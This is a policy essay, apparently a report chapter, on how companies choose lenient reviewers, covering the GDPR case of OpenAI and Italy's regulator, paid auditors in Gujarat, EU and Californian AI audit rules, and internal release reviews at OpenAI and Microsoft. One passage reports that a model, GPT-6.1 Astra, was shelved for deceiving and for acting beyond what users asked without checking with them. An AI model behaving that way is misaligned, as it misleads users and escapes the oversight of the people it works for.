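The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, combines the two kinds of rule. It applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. But if a company's handling of personal data affects people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. Moving that establishment from Rome to Dublin would change the lead authority but not the law, so it could be forum shopping but not arbitrage. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

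OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. What followed depended on a few dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | A data breach lets some users see the titles of other users' conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI registers an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily bans ChatGPT from processing Italians' data |
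| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens penalty proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the fine |

The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had failed to report the breach and had no system for checking users' ages. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned the size of the fine but considered these findings hard to contest.

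The court never considered them. According to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024. The Garante had instead tried to divide it, sending Ireland the material on continuing violations and keeping those it regarded as over before Ireland took the lead. The court found no legal basis for the division. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. The Board said that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its EU base before a final decision. It wrote that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing violations, which the judge took to mean that it also covered finished ones.

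ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) gives a practical argument for the court's reading. If jurisdiction depended on the kind of violation, an authority would have to examine the merits before it knew whether it could hear the case. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

Commentators disagree about what the Irish authority can do with the allegations against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, presumes that the authority will take them up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it has the power to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If they are right, OpenAI's move to Ireland left no authority able to review its earliest conduct. They point to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation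 by about a dozen authorities. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of these investigations by getting a subsidiary recognised a month before the first fine. Christakis and Monga think the EU's highest court may have to settle the point. A single judge issued the Rome judgment at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal.

Critics who suspect that OpenAI chose Ireland because it expected leniency can point to the Irish authority's reputation. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the privacy group noyb, which says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against big technology companies. In 2025, Ireland also appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its data protection commissioners. The 0.6% is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because billions of euros in fines are tied up in appeals, and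 companies don't appeal fines they consider lenient. Ireland issued the largest fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion against Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But an authority can issue large fines and still be slow, or reluctant to open cases.

OpenAI's motive is unclear from the dates. It registered the subsidiary before Italy imposed its ban, so it was not reacting to the ban. The registration came four days after the breach but probably took longer to prepare. Recognition came less than three weeks after Italy opened penalty proceedings, which was convenient for OpenAI, though it had presumably asked for recognition earlier.

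Ordinary business reasons would have been enough. Ireland has low corporate taxes, an English-speaking workforce and the European headquarters of Google, Meta and Apple. If every data protection authority in Europe were equally strict, an American software company might well still choose Dublin. The bundling of laws, which Pollman sees as a brake on arbitrage, works the other way in Ireland. A company that comes for the taxes gets the Irish regulator too, so a lenient regulator there could end up supervising much of the industry without a single company having gone looking for leniency. (Other national authorities can object to its decisions, and the European board can overrule it.)

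Companies that arrive from now on will find it harder to deny forum shopping. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country, and how quickly a company can get recognition there, as a "strategic lever" for managing risk.

### Do strict AI rules drive companies away?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the remark as an example of companies and politicians using international competition to argue against regulation. Altman took the remark back within days. OpenAI had registered its Irish subsidiary two months before he made the remark, and it became more firmly established in Europe over the following year.

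OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so moving to Texas would not have exempted a company that still did business in California. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. California passed a narrower law on advanced AI in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco.

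Self-driving cars offer a longer record. California has some of the strictest rules in the country, and the number of companies with a permit to test there with a safety driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Some may have moved to more lenient states, but several self-driving companies have closed or merged since the boom years, and the count doesn't distinguish between these causes. The same paper calls California the "epicenter" of testing. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). If strict rules were driving the industry out, one would expect less testing.

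Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. But regulation may not be what attracts the investment, since rich places attract investment and also tend to regulate more. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may be more mobile than steelworks because their most valuable staff can work almost anywhere, though many prefer to be near one another and investors.

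In most documented cases, AI companies have responded to strict rules by withholding products rather than relocating. Meta and Apple held back AI products from Europe and sold less, but kept their laboratories where they were. Europeans went without the products, which is a real drawback of regulation, but a market-state rule has this effect when a company will not meet its terms. Uber's move to Arizona was a clear case of relocation, but it involved 16 cars, and Uber was testing in California again about three months later.

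There are reasons not to dismiss the warnings entirely. A start-up that opens in Texas instead of California does not count as a departure, just as a new bank's choice of charter does not count as a switch. A company can also train a model in a data centre abroad without moving its staff. And if a government weakens its rules because a company threatens to leave, the company no longer has a reason to go, so there is no departure to observe. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew several federal AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States.

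How seriously a government should take a warning that companies will leave depends on what its rule covers. Companies could avoid a limit on training AI models within its borders by training elsewhere, and they might still sell the models to its citizens. A rule on what companies may sell there applies wherever they are based. In that case the threat to take seriously is that they will withhold the product, and a large market like California or the EU can refuse to give in more safely than a small one.

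## Choosing a paid auditor or certifier

A bank regulator funded by fees can lose a bank to a rival regulator, but it remains a government agency with legal powers and other banks to supervise. A private auditor that refuses to approve a client may lose that client and get nothing in return. Governments already rely on private auditors to check factories, medical devices and company accounts, and six big AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

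### Why payment by the client adds pressure

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in profit from the developer of the medical agent over several years, and the developer will leave if the auditor refuses to approve the agent. An auditor who cared only about money would approve an unsafe agent whenever *m* > *q* × *L*, where *m* is the profit from keeping the client, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the false approval, and *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor. If the chance of exposure is 2%, that cost would have to exceed $50 million to deter the auditor, and a small firm can't lose more than it is worth, which is less than that.

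This pressure differs from any in the courts or among bank regulators because a paying client can make a strict reviewer lenient, whereas patent owners looked for judges who already suited them. The client may not even have to switch auditors, since the auditor knows the client could. In the extreme case, every auditor is equally lenient, so no client gains by switching and a researcher looking for forum shopping would find none.

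This can happen even when auditors are not corrupt. Research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues suggests that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest.

Two credit rating agencies rated the same companies, much as state and federal examiners assessed the same banks, but the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. One would expect this if the money affected the ratings, though companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also differ in other ways.

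The usual argument for expecting paid auditors to be strict is that they have reputations to protect. If buyers ignore certificates from lenient auditors, as in Lerner and Tirole's model, clients will pay for a strict auditor. This requires buyers who can tell strict auditors from lenient ones and who lose something when a certificate is wrong. Where a law merely requires a certificate, the client may want the cheapest one the law accepts.

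### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to submit private audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

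To limit conflicts of interest, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But everyone involved considered the reports unreliable. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

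Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of the plants under new rules, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
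2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
4. In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

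Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with another team's measurements at the same plants, under both systems.

Under the old rules, the reports were largely made up. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. A reading just below the limit attracts little attention and takes no effort to invent. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors wrote down a convenient number without measuring.

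Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit for soot and dust.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better auditors alone therefore don't explain why the new system did better. The firms' leniency depended on who chose and paid them and on whether anyone checked their work. A regulator that tried to fix this by striking lenient firms off a list could have removed competent auditors and left their replacements with the same reasons to lie.

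#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

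The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Plants responded to honest audits where they expected a penalty, and the board was far more likely to threaten the worst polluters. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution under one and a half times the limit. An honest audit of the medical agent would likewise achieve little if nobody with power over the developer acted on it.

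The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the cost of reducing it.

#### Which change did the work?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show what random assignment would do by itself. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise back-check at one old-system plant also became more accurate at others.

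Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. Even with checks, auditors would have a reason to seem lenient if plants still chose whom to hire. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will skip it. In terms of the inequality above, assignment and central pay shrink *m*, while back-checks raise *q*. These measures make a bribe more expensive, though still possible.

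Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can. But 3ie found that by 2019 the state had not introduced on-site back-checks, and board officials were still reading the reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". The 80% figure therefore applies to the experiment, and the version Gujarat runs may do less well.

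Two other Indian states considered the model and kept their old rules, under which plants certify themselves. In August 2025, however, India's national government issued rules that create a profession of registered environmental auditors and assign them audits at random, according to TaxTMI's summary. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

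AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits in one way and easier in another. A chimney's emissions have a legal limit and a standard measuring instrument, and a second team can repeat the reading. No comparable instrument measures whether a model will deceive its users. However, a plant's emissions vary from week to week, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the medical agent for a second team to test. Back-checks would suit the parts of an AI audit that involve running tests, but would be less useful for opinions about a company's safety culture.

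### A fake hip and a fake trial

Outsiders can also test reviewers by sending them something they ought to refuse. In 2012, journalists from The Daily Telegraph and the medical journal BMJ posed as representatives of an invented Chinese company with an invented hip implant. They modelled the implant on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled in 2010, and the fake implant's paperwork showed the same kind of danger. They approached several notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law. Some were keen to have the business, and one in the Czech Republic was prepared to accept the design.

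The manufacturer would have needed only one acceptance, because a certificate from any notified body allowed it to sell throughout the EU. It had no commercial reason to seek a strict body, since hospitals in Germany or Spain saw the same mark on the product whichever body had approved it.

The American test concerned ethics boards for medical research. *Human Subjects Research* (GAO, 2009) describes how investigators working for Congress forged documents and made up companies and a medical device. They sent three private boards a trial proposal based on one that, according to *Human research subjects protection* (Reynolds, 2009), a board had rejected some years earlier.

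Two of the three boards were appalled by the proposal. According to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*, their comments included "a piece of junk", and one member had never seen a riskier proposal there. The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, judged it "probably pretty safe" and unanimously gave it the only approval a real sponsor would have needed.

Coast said afterwards that it had trusted the professional credentials of its distinguished members. Being caught led it to close within months. But without an undercover investigation by Congress's auditors, its clients might never have learned how it compared with other boards, and those who wanted easy approval would have had no reason to complain.

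The investigators also invented an ethics board, and the federal health department accepted it as fit to oversee research. Official recognition of a reviewer means little if the government checks only the reviewer's paperwork.

Neither test shows how often real applicants shop. Each involved one fake product, and the journalists and investigators were looking for weak reviewers. But the tests show how much reviewers can disagree about the same case, which comparisons of approval rates cannot show. They also weaken the FDA's case for dropping its disclosure rule in 2006. The agency had relied on comments from people who mostly had not come across board shopping. Three years later, it emerged that a sponsor whose proposal had appalled two boards could have taken it to a third and won unanimous approval. No federal rule would have required the sponsor to mention the other two.

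### What EU law makes developers disclose

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a rule of the kind that the FDA dropped. A developer that needs a certificate may apply to any notified body that covers its type of system. Under Annex VII, the developer must declare in writing in its application that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn and, on request, about those they have issued.

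In Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model, a certifier that reveals its refusals loses applicants to its rivals. Article 45 prevents this by requiring every notified body to reveal refusals. However, the information goes to other certifiers and the authorities, not to the buyers in the model.

By the earlier calculation, telling reviewers about refusals could cut the share of unsafe systems approved by more than half, but several routes remain open under the AI Act:

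- A developer that expects a refusal can withdraw first, leaving no refusal to report.
- A developer that changes its system can argue that the next application is not "the same".
- A developer can sound out several notified bodies before lodging anything, as the journalists did with their hip.
- A developer that starts with the most lenient body never gets a refusal at all.

The last two are the most serious, as the fake hip shows. The medical device law in force in 2012 already required manufacturers to declare that no other notified body had the same application, and required notified bodies to tell each other of refusals. These rules can keep a developer from collecting second opinions in secret, but they don't make a lenient reviewer any stricter.

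The EU's newer medical device law, passed in 2017, closes the first route. A manufacturer must declare whether it has withdrawn an earlier application before a decision, and give details of any refusal by another notified body. When a manufacturer withdraws, the notified body must tell the others. These rules go further than the AI Act, and they would apply to the medical agent because high-risk AI in medical devices is certified under the procedure for devices. They would have caught an AI equivalent of Colonial Bank, which left its regulator before the regulator could downgrade it.

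Very few AI systems will go through Annex VII. The Act lists eight areas in which uses of AI can count as high-risk, among them hiring, education, credit and border control. In seven of them the developer assesses its own system, so it has no outside reviewer to choose. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, and even there a developer that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess itself. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a national authority takes the notified body's place and the developer can't choose its reviewer. The procedure doesn't apply to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

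Europe's best safeguards against certificate shopping cover a small part of the AI market where developers have little opportunity to shop. For most high-risk systems, developers review their own work, which is the most lenient kind of review.

### The White House accord

In the United States the largest commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord that they described as "morally binding". It commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

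1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

The third layer uses the word "independent" twice but does not define it. It sets no qualifications for auditors and has no rules about who should choose or pay them, or about earlier or abandoned audits. A company could keep its promise and still hire a former business partner, dismiss an auditor halfway through, or interview five firms and pick the most accommodating.

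Another weakness is that the auditors must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the developer of the medical agent decides to test for wrong doses once a year, an auditor can truthfully report that the annual test took place. A company with modest controls can therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious controls, even if the same auditor examines both and is not lenient.

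In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each will hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, but the audits have no deadline.

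The companies will pick their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may be able to help write the rules it will later check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, and about audits so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai also points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

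The small number of AI companies makes the problem worse. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives when there are few of them, because each has a reputation worth protecting, but under the accord the clients are few. A firm that specialises in auditing the most advanced AI models has six possible customers, so it could lose a sixth of its market by offending one. Large accounting firms with other business would be less exposed, although they might also sell the same AI companies tax advice or consulting and want to keep selling it.

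Under the accord, unlike in Gujarat's old system, everyone can see who the six companies are, and journalists, customers and investors will be curious about whom they hire. A company that chose an obscure firm with no relevant experience would attract comment. But publicity can only discourage companies from choosing an obviously bad auditor, since it doesn't reveal which of two respectable firms asks fewer questions.

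### California's auditors

Under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, the state designates private AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their pay must not depend on the result of an audit.

That ban removes the most direct incentive, since an auditor can't charge $100,000 for a refusal and $500,000 for an approval. But an auditor that approves is still more likely to be rehired next year, even if this year's fee is the same either way. Gujarat had limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports, and auditors there still gave plants the favorable reports they wanted.

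SB 813 also does not require developers to disclose earlier or abandoned audits. If one IVO finds that the medical agent doubles some patients' doses, the developer can stop the audit and approach another IVO without mentioning the first audit. State designation might narrow the differences between IVOs if the state checks their work as well as their applications. If it does not, and every IVO's approval carries the same official weight, a developer has little reason to choose a demanding one.

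Another California bill, AB 1405, focused on auditors. In its 2025 form, it would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would also have required auditors to give the client a written report with prescribed contents. The register would have helped a buyer check whether an auditor was listed, but the bill contained no general duty on developers to disclose previous audits. A client could therefore have withheld an earlier report from the next auditor.

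The main rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Who chooses the reviewer | Independence | Earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | Fixed fee | The plant cannot replace its assigned auditor |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | The developer | No part in designing or selling the system | No duplicate application; reviewers share refusals |
| EU medical device law | The manufacturer | No part in designing or selling the device | Manufacturer declares refusals and withdrawals |
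| White House accord | The company | Required but undefined | No rule |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, from designated IVOs | Pay cannot depend on the result | No duty to disclose |

Only Gujarat takes the choice of reviewer away from the firm under review, and only the EU laws require that a second reviewer be told about the first, so no AI rule in the table does both.

### Proposals for auditing advanced AI

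Most proposals for auditing the biggest AI developers focus on the quality of auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an independent board to oversee AI auditors, like the one that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since 2002. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality.

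These measures would exclude the worst auditors. But Coast's members had credentials, and Gujarat's auditors had to hold degrees in relevant sciences. An auditor who is qualified to measure pollution can still have a reason not to measure it accurately. Conflict-of-interest rules would need to treat the ordinary audit fee as a conflict, and auditors paid by their clients are unlikely to suggest that.

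*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade would require only a brief audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest would require checks that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. Grades might let customers see that one certificate took more work than another, which they must be able to do for Lerner and Tirole's market to reward strictness. They would help less in distinguishing two auditors who apply the same grade differently.

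A version of the accord modelled on Gujarat would go further. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign each of them an auditor from a qualified list. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests without warning, and auditors whose results it confirmed could earn more. Congress has been reluctant to impose even a milder rule on financial audits. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform left out that requirement.

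AI developers can reasonably object to such a system. An auditor may need access to unreleased models and security arrangements, and each extra firm with access is another target for thieves. A randomly assigned auditor may know little about the company's systems and take months to learn them. Duflo and colleagues accept a similar point about financial accounts and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Developers also argue that there are no settled standards to audit against. This is a better argument against giving a certificate legal force than against letting an outsider inspect the systems, and it also applies to auditors the developers choose themselves.

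Cost is a more serious problem for small developers, who might be unable to afford an audit designed for OpenAI. An audit requirement could exempt them or depend on the product's risk, but then companies near the threshold would have a reason to stay just below it.

Industry's objections sometimes reveal another weakness in the system. Gujarat's manufacturers went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board did nothing with the reports. They lost, but their complaint was largely true, even though they were buying false reports themselves. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use, and auditors had less reason to be accurate when nobody used them.

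Audit firms want rules that would bring them business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't." The article discloses that Desai, who wrote it, runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Strict entry requirements would also protect established firms from new competitors, and could raise prices.

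Audit firms can be right to support stricter rules even when they stand to gain from them. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it had room for, probably because it paid a fair price for honest work. Auditors who want to do the job properly lose clients to those who don't, so rules against cheating help honest auditors as well as the public. One way to tell whether a firm wants honest audits or less competition is to check which reforms it leaves out. Many firms will support accreditation, which limits who can compete with them. Random assignment would limit their freedom to win clients, and back-checks would expose their mistakes, so a firm that supported those too would be more convincing.

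A cheaper reform would borrow a rule from financial auditing. When an American listed company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must tell investors within four business days. It must describe any serious disagreements with the auditor over the last two financial years, and the departing auditor writes a letter stating whether the account is accurate. The same rule for AI would cover audits that a developer abandons before there is a result, which SB 813 does not cover. It would not address a company that chooses a lenient auditor at the start and keeps it.

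## Choosing among reviewers inside one company or government

A team inside a large organisation can choose its reviewer without moving, filing again or paying anyone. Suppose the medical agent is nearly finished. The project team decides whether to send it to the safety team or the health team. It also writes the description, which might call the agent a treatment tool or an appointment assistant that answers questions. If the health team approved an earlier version that gave only general advice, the project team may decide that the approval also covers the new version, which changes doses. These decisions look like routine paperwork, and the people making them usually want the product to launch.

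The hardest of these questions to police is whether an old approval covers a new version, because software changes constantly and nobody wants a full review of every update. OpenAI's policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks are "not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". The rule is sensible, but someone has to judge whether the old report addresses the new model's risks before the review needed to find out.

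### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so the board's authority depended on both companies submitting their plans to it.

Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. It found that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. When The New York Times reported an earlier version of the story in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. The company then corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand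 but had approved them later.

According to these accounts, Microsoft bypassed the reviewer rather than forum shopping, since no second, more lenient body approved the test. The later approval does little to fix this, because a board consulted after a test has begun can no longer protect the first people exposed to it.

OpenAI's own directors also relied on the joint safety board's decisions. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, chief executive Sam Altman told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the Indian test. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If Toner was right, the safety board never gave two of the approvals Altman reported, and a shared list of its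 decisions would have shown the directors the error immediately.

The second dispute is about whether a later model needed the board's review. In 2026, the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman heard sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she said Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to Techyes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. AI Directory reports that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and that Murati sent the model through the board anyway.

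Altman may have been trying to bypass the board, knowing the lawyers had said no such thing, or he may have misread a lawyer's remark. Murati's testimony supports the first explanation, but she was describing a conversation with a colleague whose management she criticised, and a mismatch between two people's recollections can't show what either of them intended. Altman would have been forum shopping if he took the question to the lawyers because he expected them to be more lenient than the board, but nothing in her account suggests that. The safeguard that worked was Murati's decision to check, which would have been unnecessary if the lawyers had filed a written ruling where she could see it.

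### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's internal review has also stopped a major product. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The decision was presumably expensive, because the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

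This is good evidence that internal reviewers don't always give way when money is at stake, but weaker evidence about forum shopping. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, that makes recommendations to its leaders, and a committee of directors that oversees major releases. A flagship model is too conspicuous to avoid either group. A team can more easily claim that a minor update or a tool for one customer needs no review, and if the team picks a lenient reviewer, the press is unlikely to find out.

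The two cases also differed in who controlled the launch. OpenAI both tested Astra and decided whether to release it, whereas in India the company that wanted the test could start it without the board.

### The president's lawyers

In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether American operations in Libya had become illegal. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, generally gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised, and that period ended in May. By then the campaign consisted largely of drone strikes and support for allied bombing, and Obama could continue it only if it did not count as hostilities.

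The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settles such questions for the executive branch. It collects the views of other agencies' lawyers and gives an answer that the government treats as binding, although a president can overrule it. This time, as Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times that June, the White House took the lawyers' views without asking the office for a formal opinion. The office's acting head, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's top lawyer thought the campaign amounted to hostilities. Obama instead adopted the opposite view, held by the White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, and continued the campaign.

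Critics thought Obama had picked the lawyers who gave the answer he wanted. In his defence, he was in charge of all of them, the statute does not define hostilities, and Koh had to defend the reasoning in public before a Senate committee. Obama may have found Koh's argument better. But the procedure mattered whatever his motive, because it made an office whose answer usually ends the discussion one adviser among several. That office never issued a formal opinion, so Obama had none to overrule.

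A company could do this without anyone noticing. The head of the medical agent project could ask the safety, health and legal teams to "share their thoughts", hear two objections and one endorsement, and proceed on the endorsement, with no refusal on file.

### How the FDA assigns mixed products

Some medical products combine a drug and a device. A drug-coated stent, for example, is a small tube that holds an artery open and releases a drug from its coating. The FDA reviews drugs and devices in separate centres with different procedures, so a manufacturer would often have a reason to prefer one centre. American law assigns the product to the centre responsible for its "primary mode of action", so the manufacturer cannot choose. The FDA's regulations define this as the mode of action expected to contribute most to the product's overall therapeutic effect. A coated stent works mainly by holding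 the artery open, so the device centre leads the review.

When a combination product's primary mode of action is unclear, the FDA assigns it to the centre that already handles combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If there is no such centre, the FDA chooses the one with the most expertise in the most important questions the product raises. An unsure manufacturer can ask the FDA's Office of Combination Products for a ruling and recommend a centre. If the FDA does not answer within 60 days, the recommendation stands. This deadline protects manufacturers from endless delay, but it also lets them choose their reviewer when the office is slow.

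Manufacturers keep some influence because they design the product and decide what to claim for it, but changing how a product works on the body is much harder than changing its label or setting up a subsidiary.

The rule can bind the agency as well. The FDA used to argue that it could regulate a product as a drug if the product met the legal definitions of both a drug and a device. In *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the agency generally had to regulate such a product as a device.

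An AI company could write a similar rule for its own committees. For instance, any system that recommends treatment might go to the health team, however the project team describes it. The rule would also need to cover systems that fall under more than one team, such as the medical agent, which recommends treatment and acts on its own. Without a tie-breaker or a requirement that both teams approve, the project team would again choose its reviewer.

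### Federal agencies that review their own AI

Each big American agency has a chief AI officer who can excuse its AI systems from federal risk rules. The White House budget office, OMB, set the current rules in an April 2025 memo. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that did not comply.

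An agency team that wants to avoid some of these requirements has several options:

| Route | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of one or more requirements | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Central tracking, report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification, public summary |
| Small, temporary pilot | Chief AI officer | Central tracking |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official" | Written notice to the chief AI officer, public summary |

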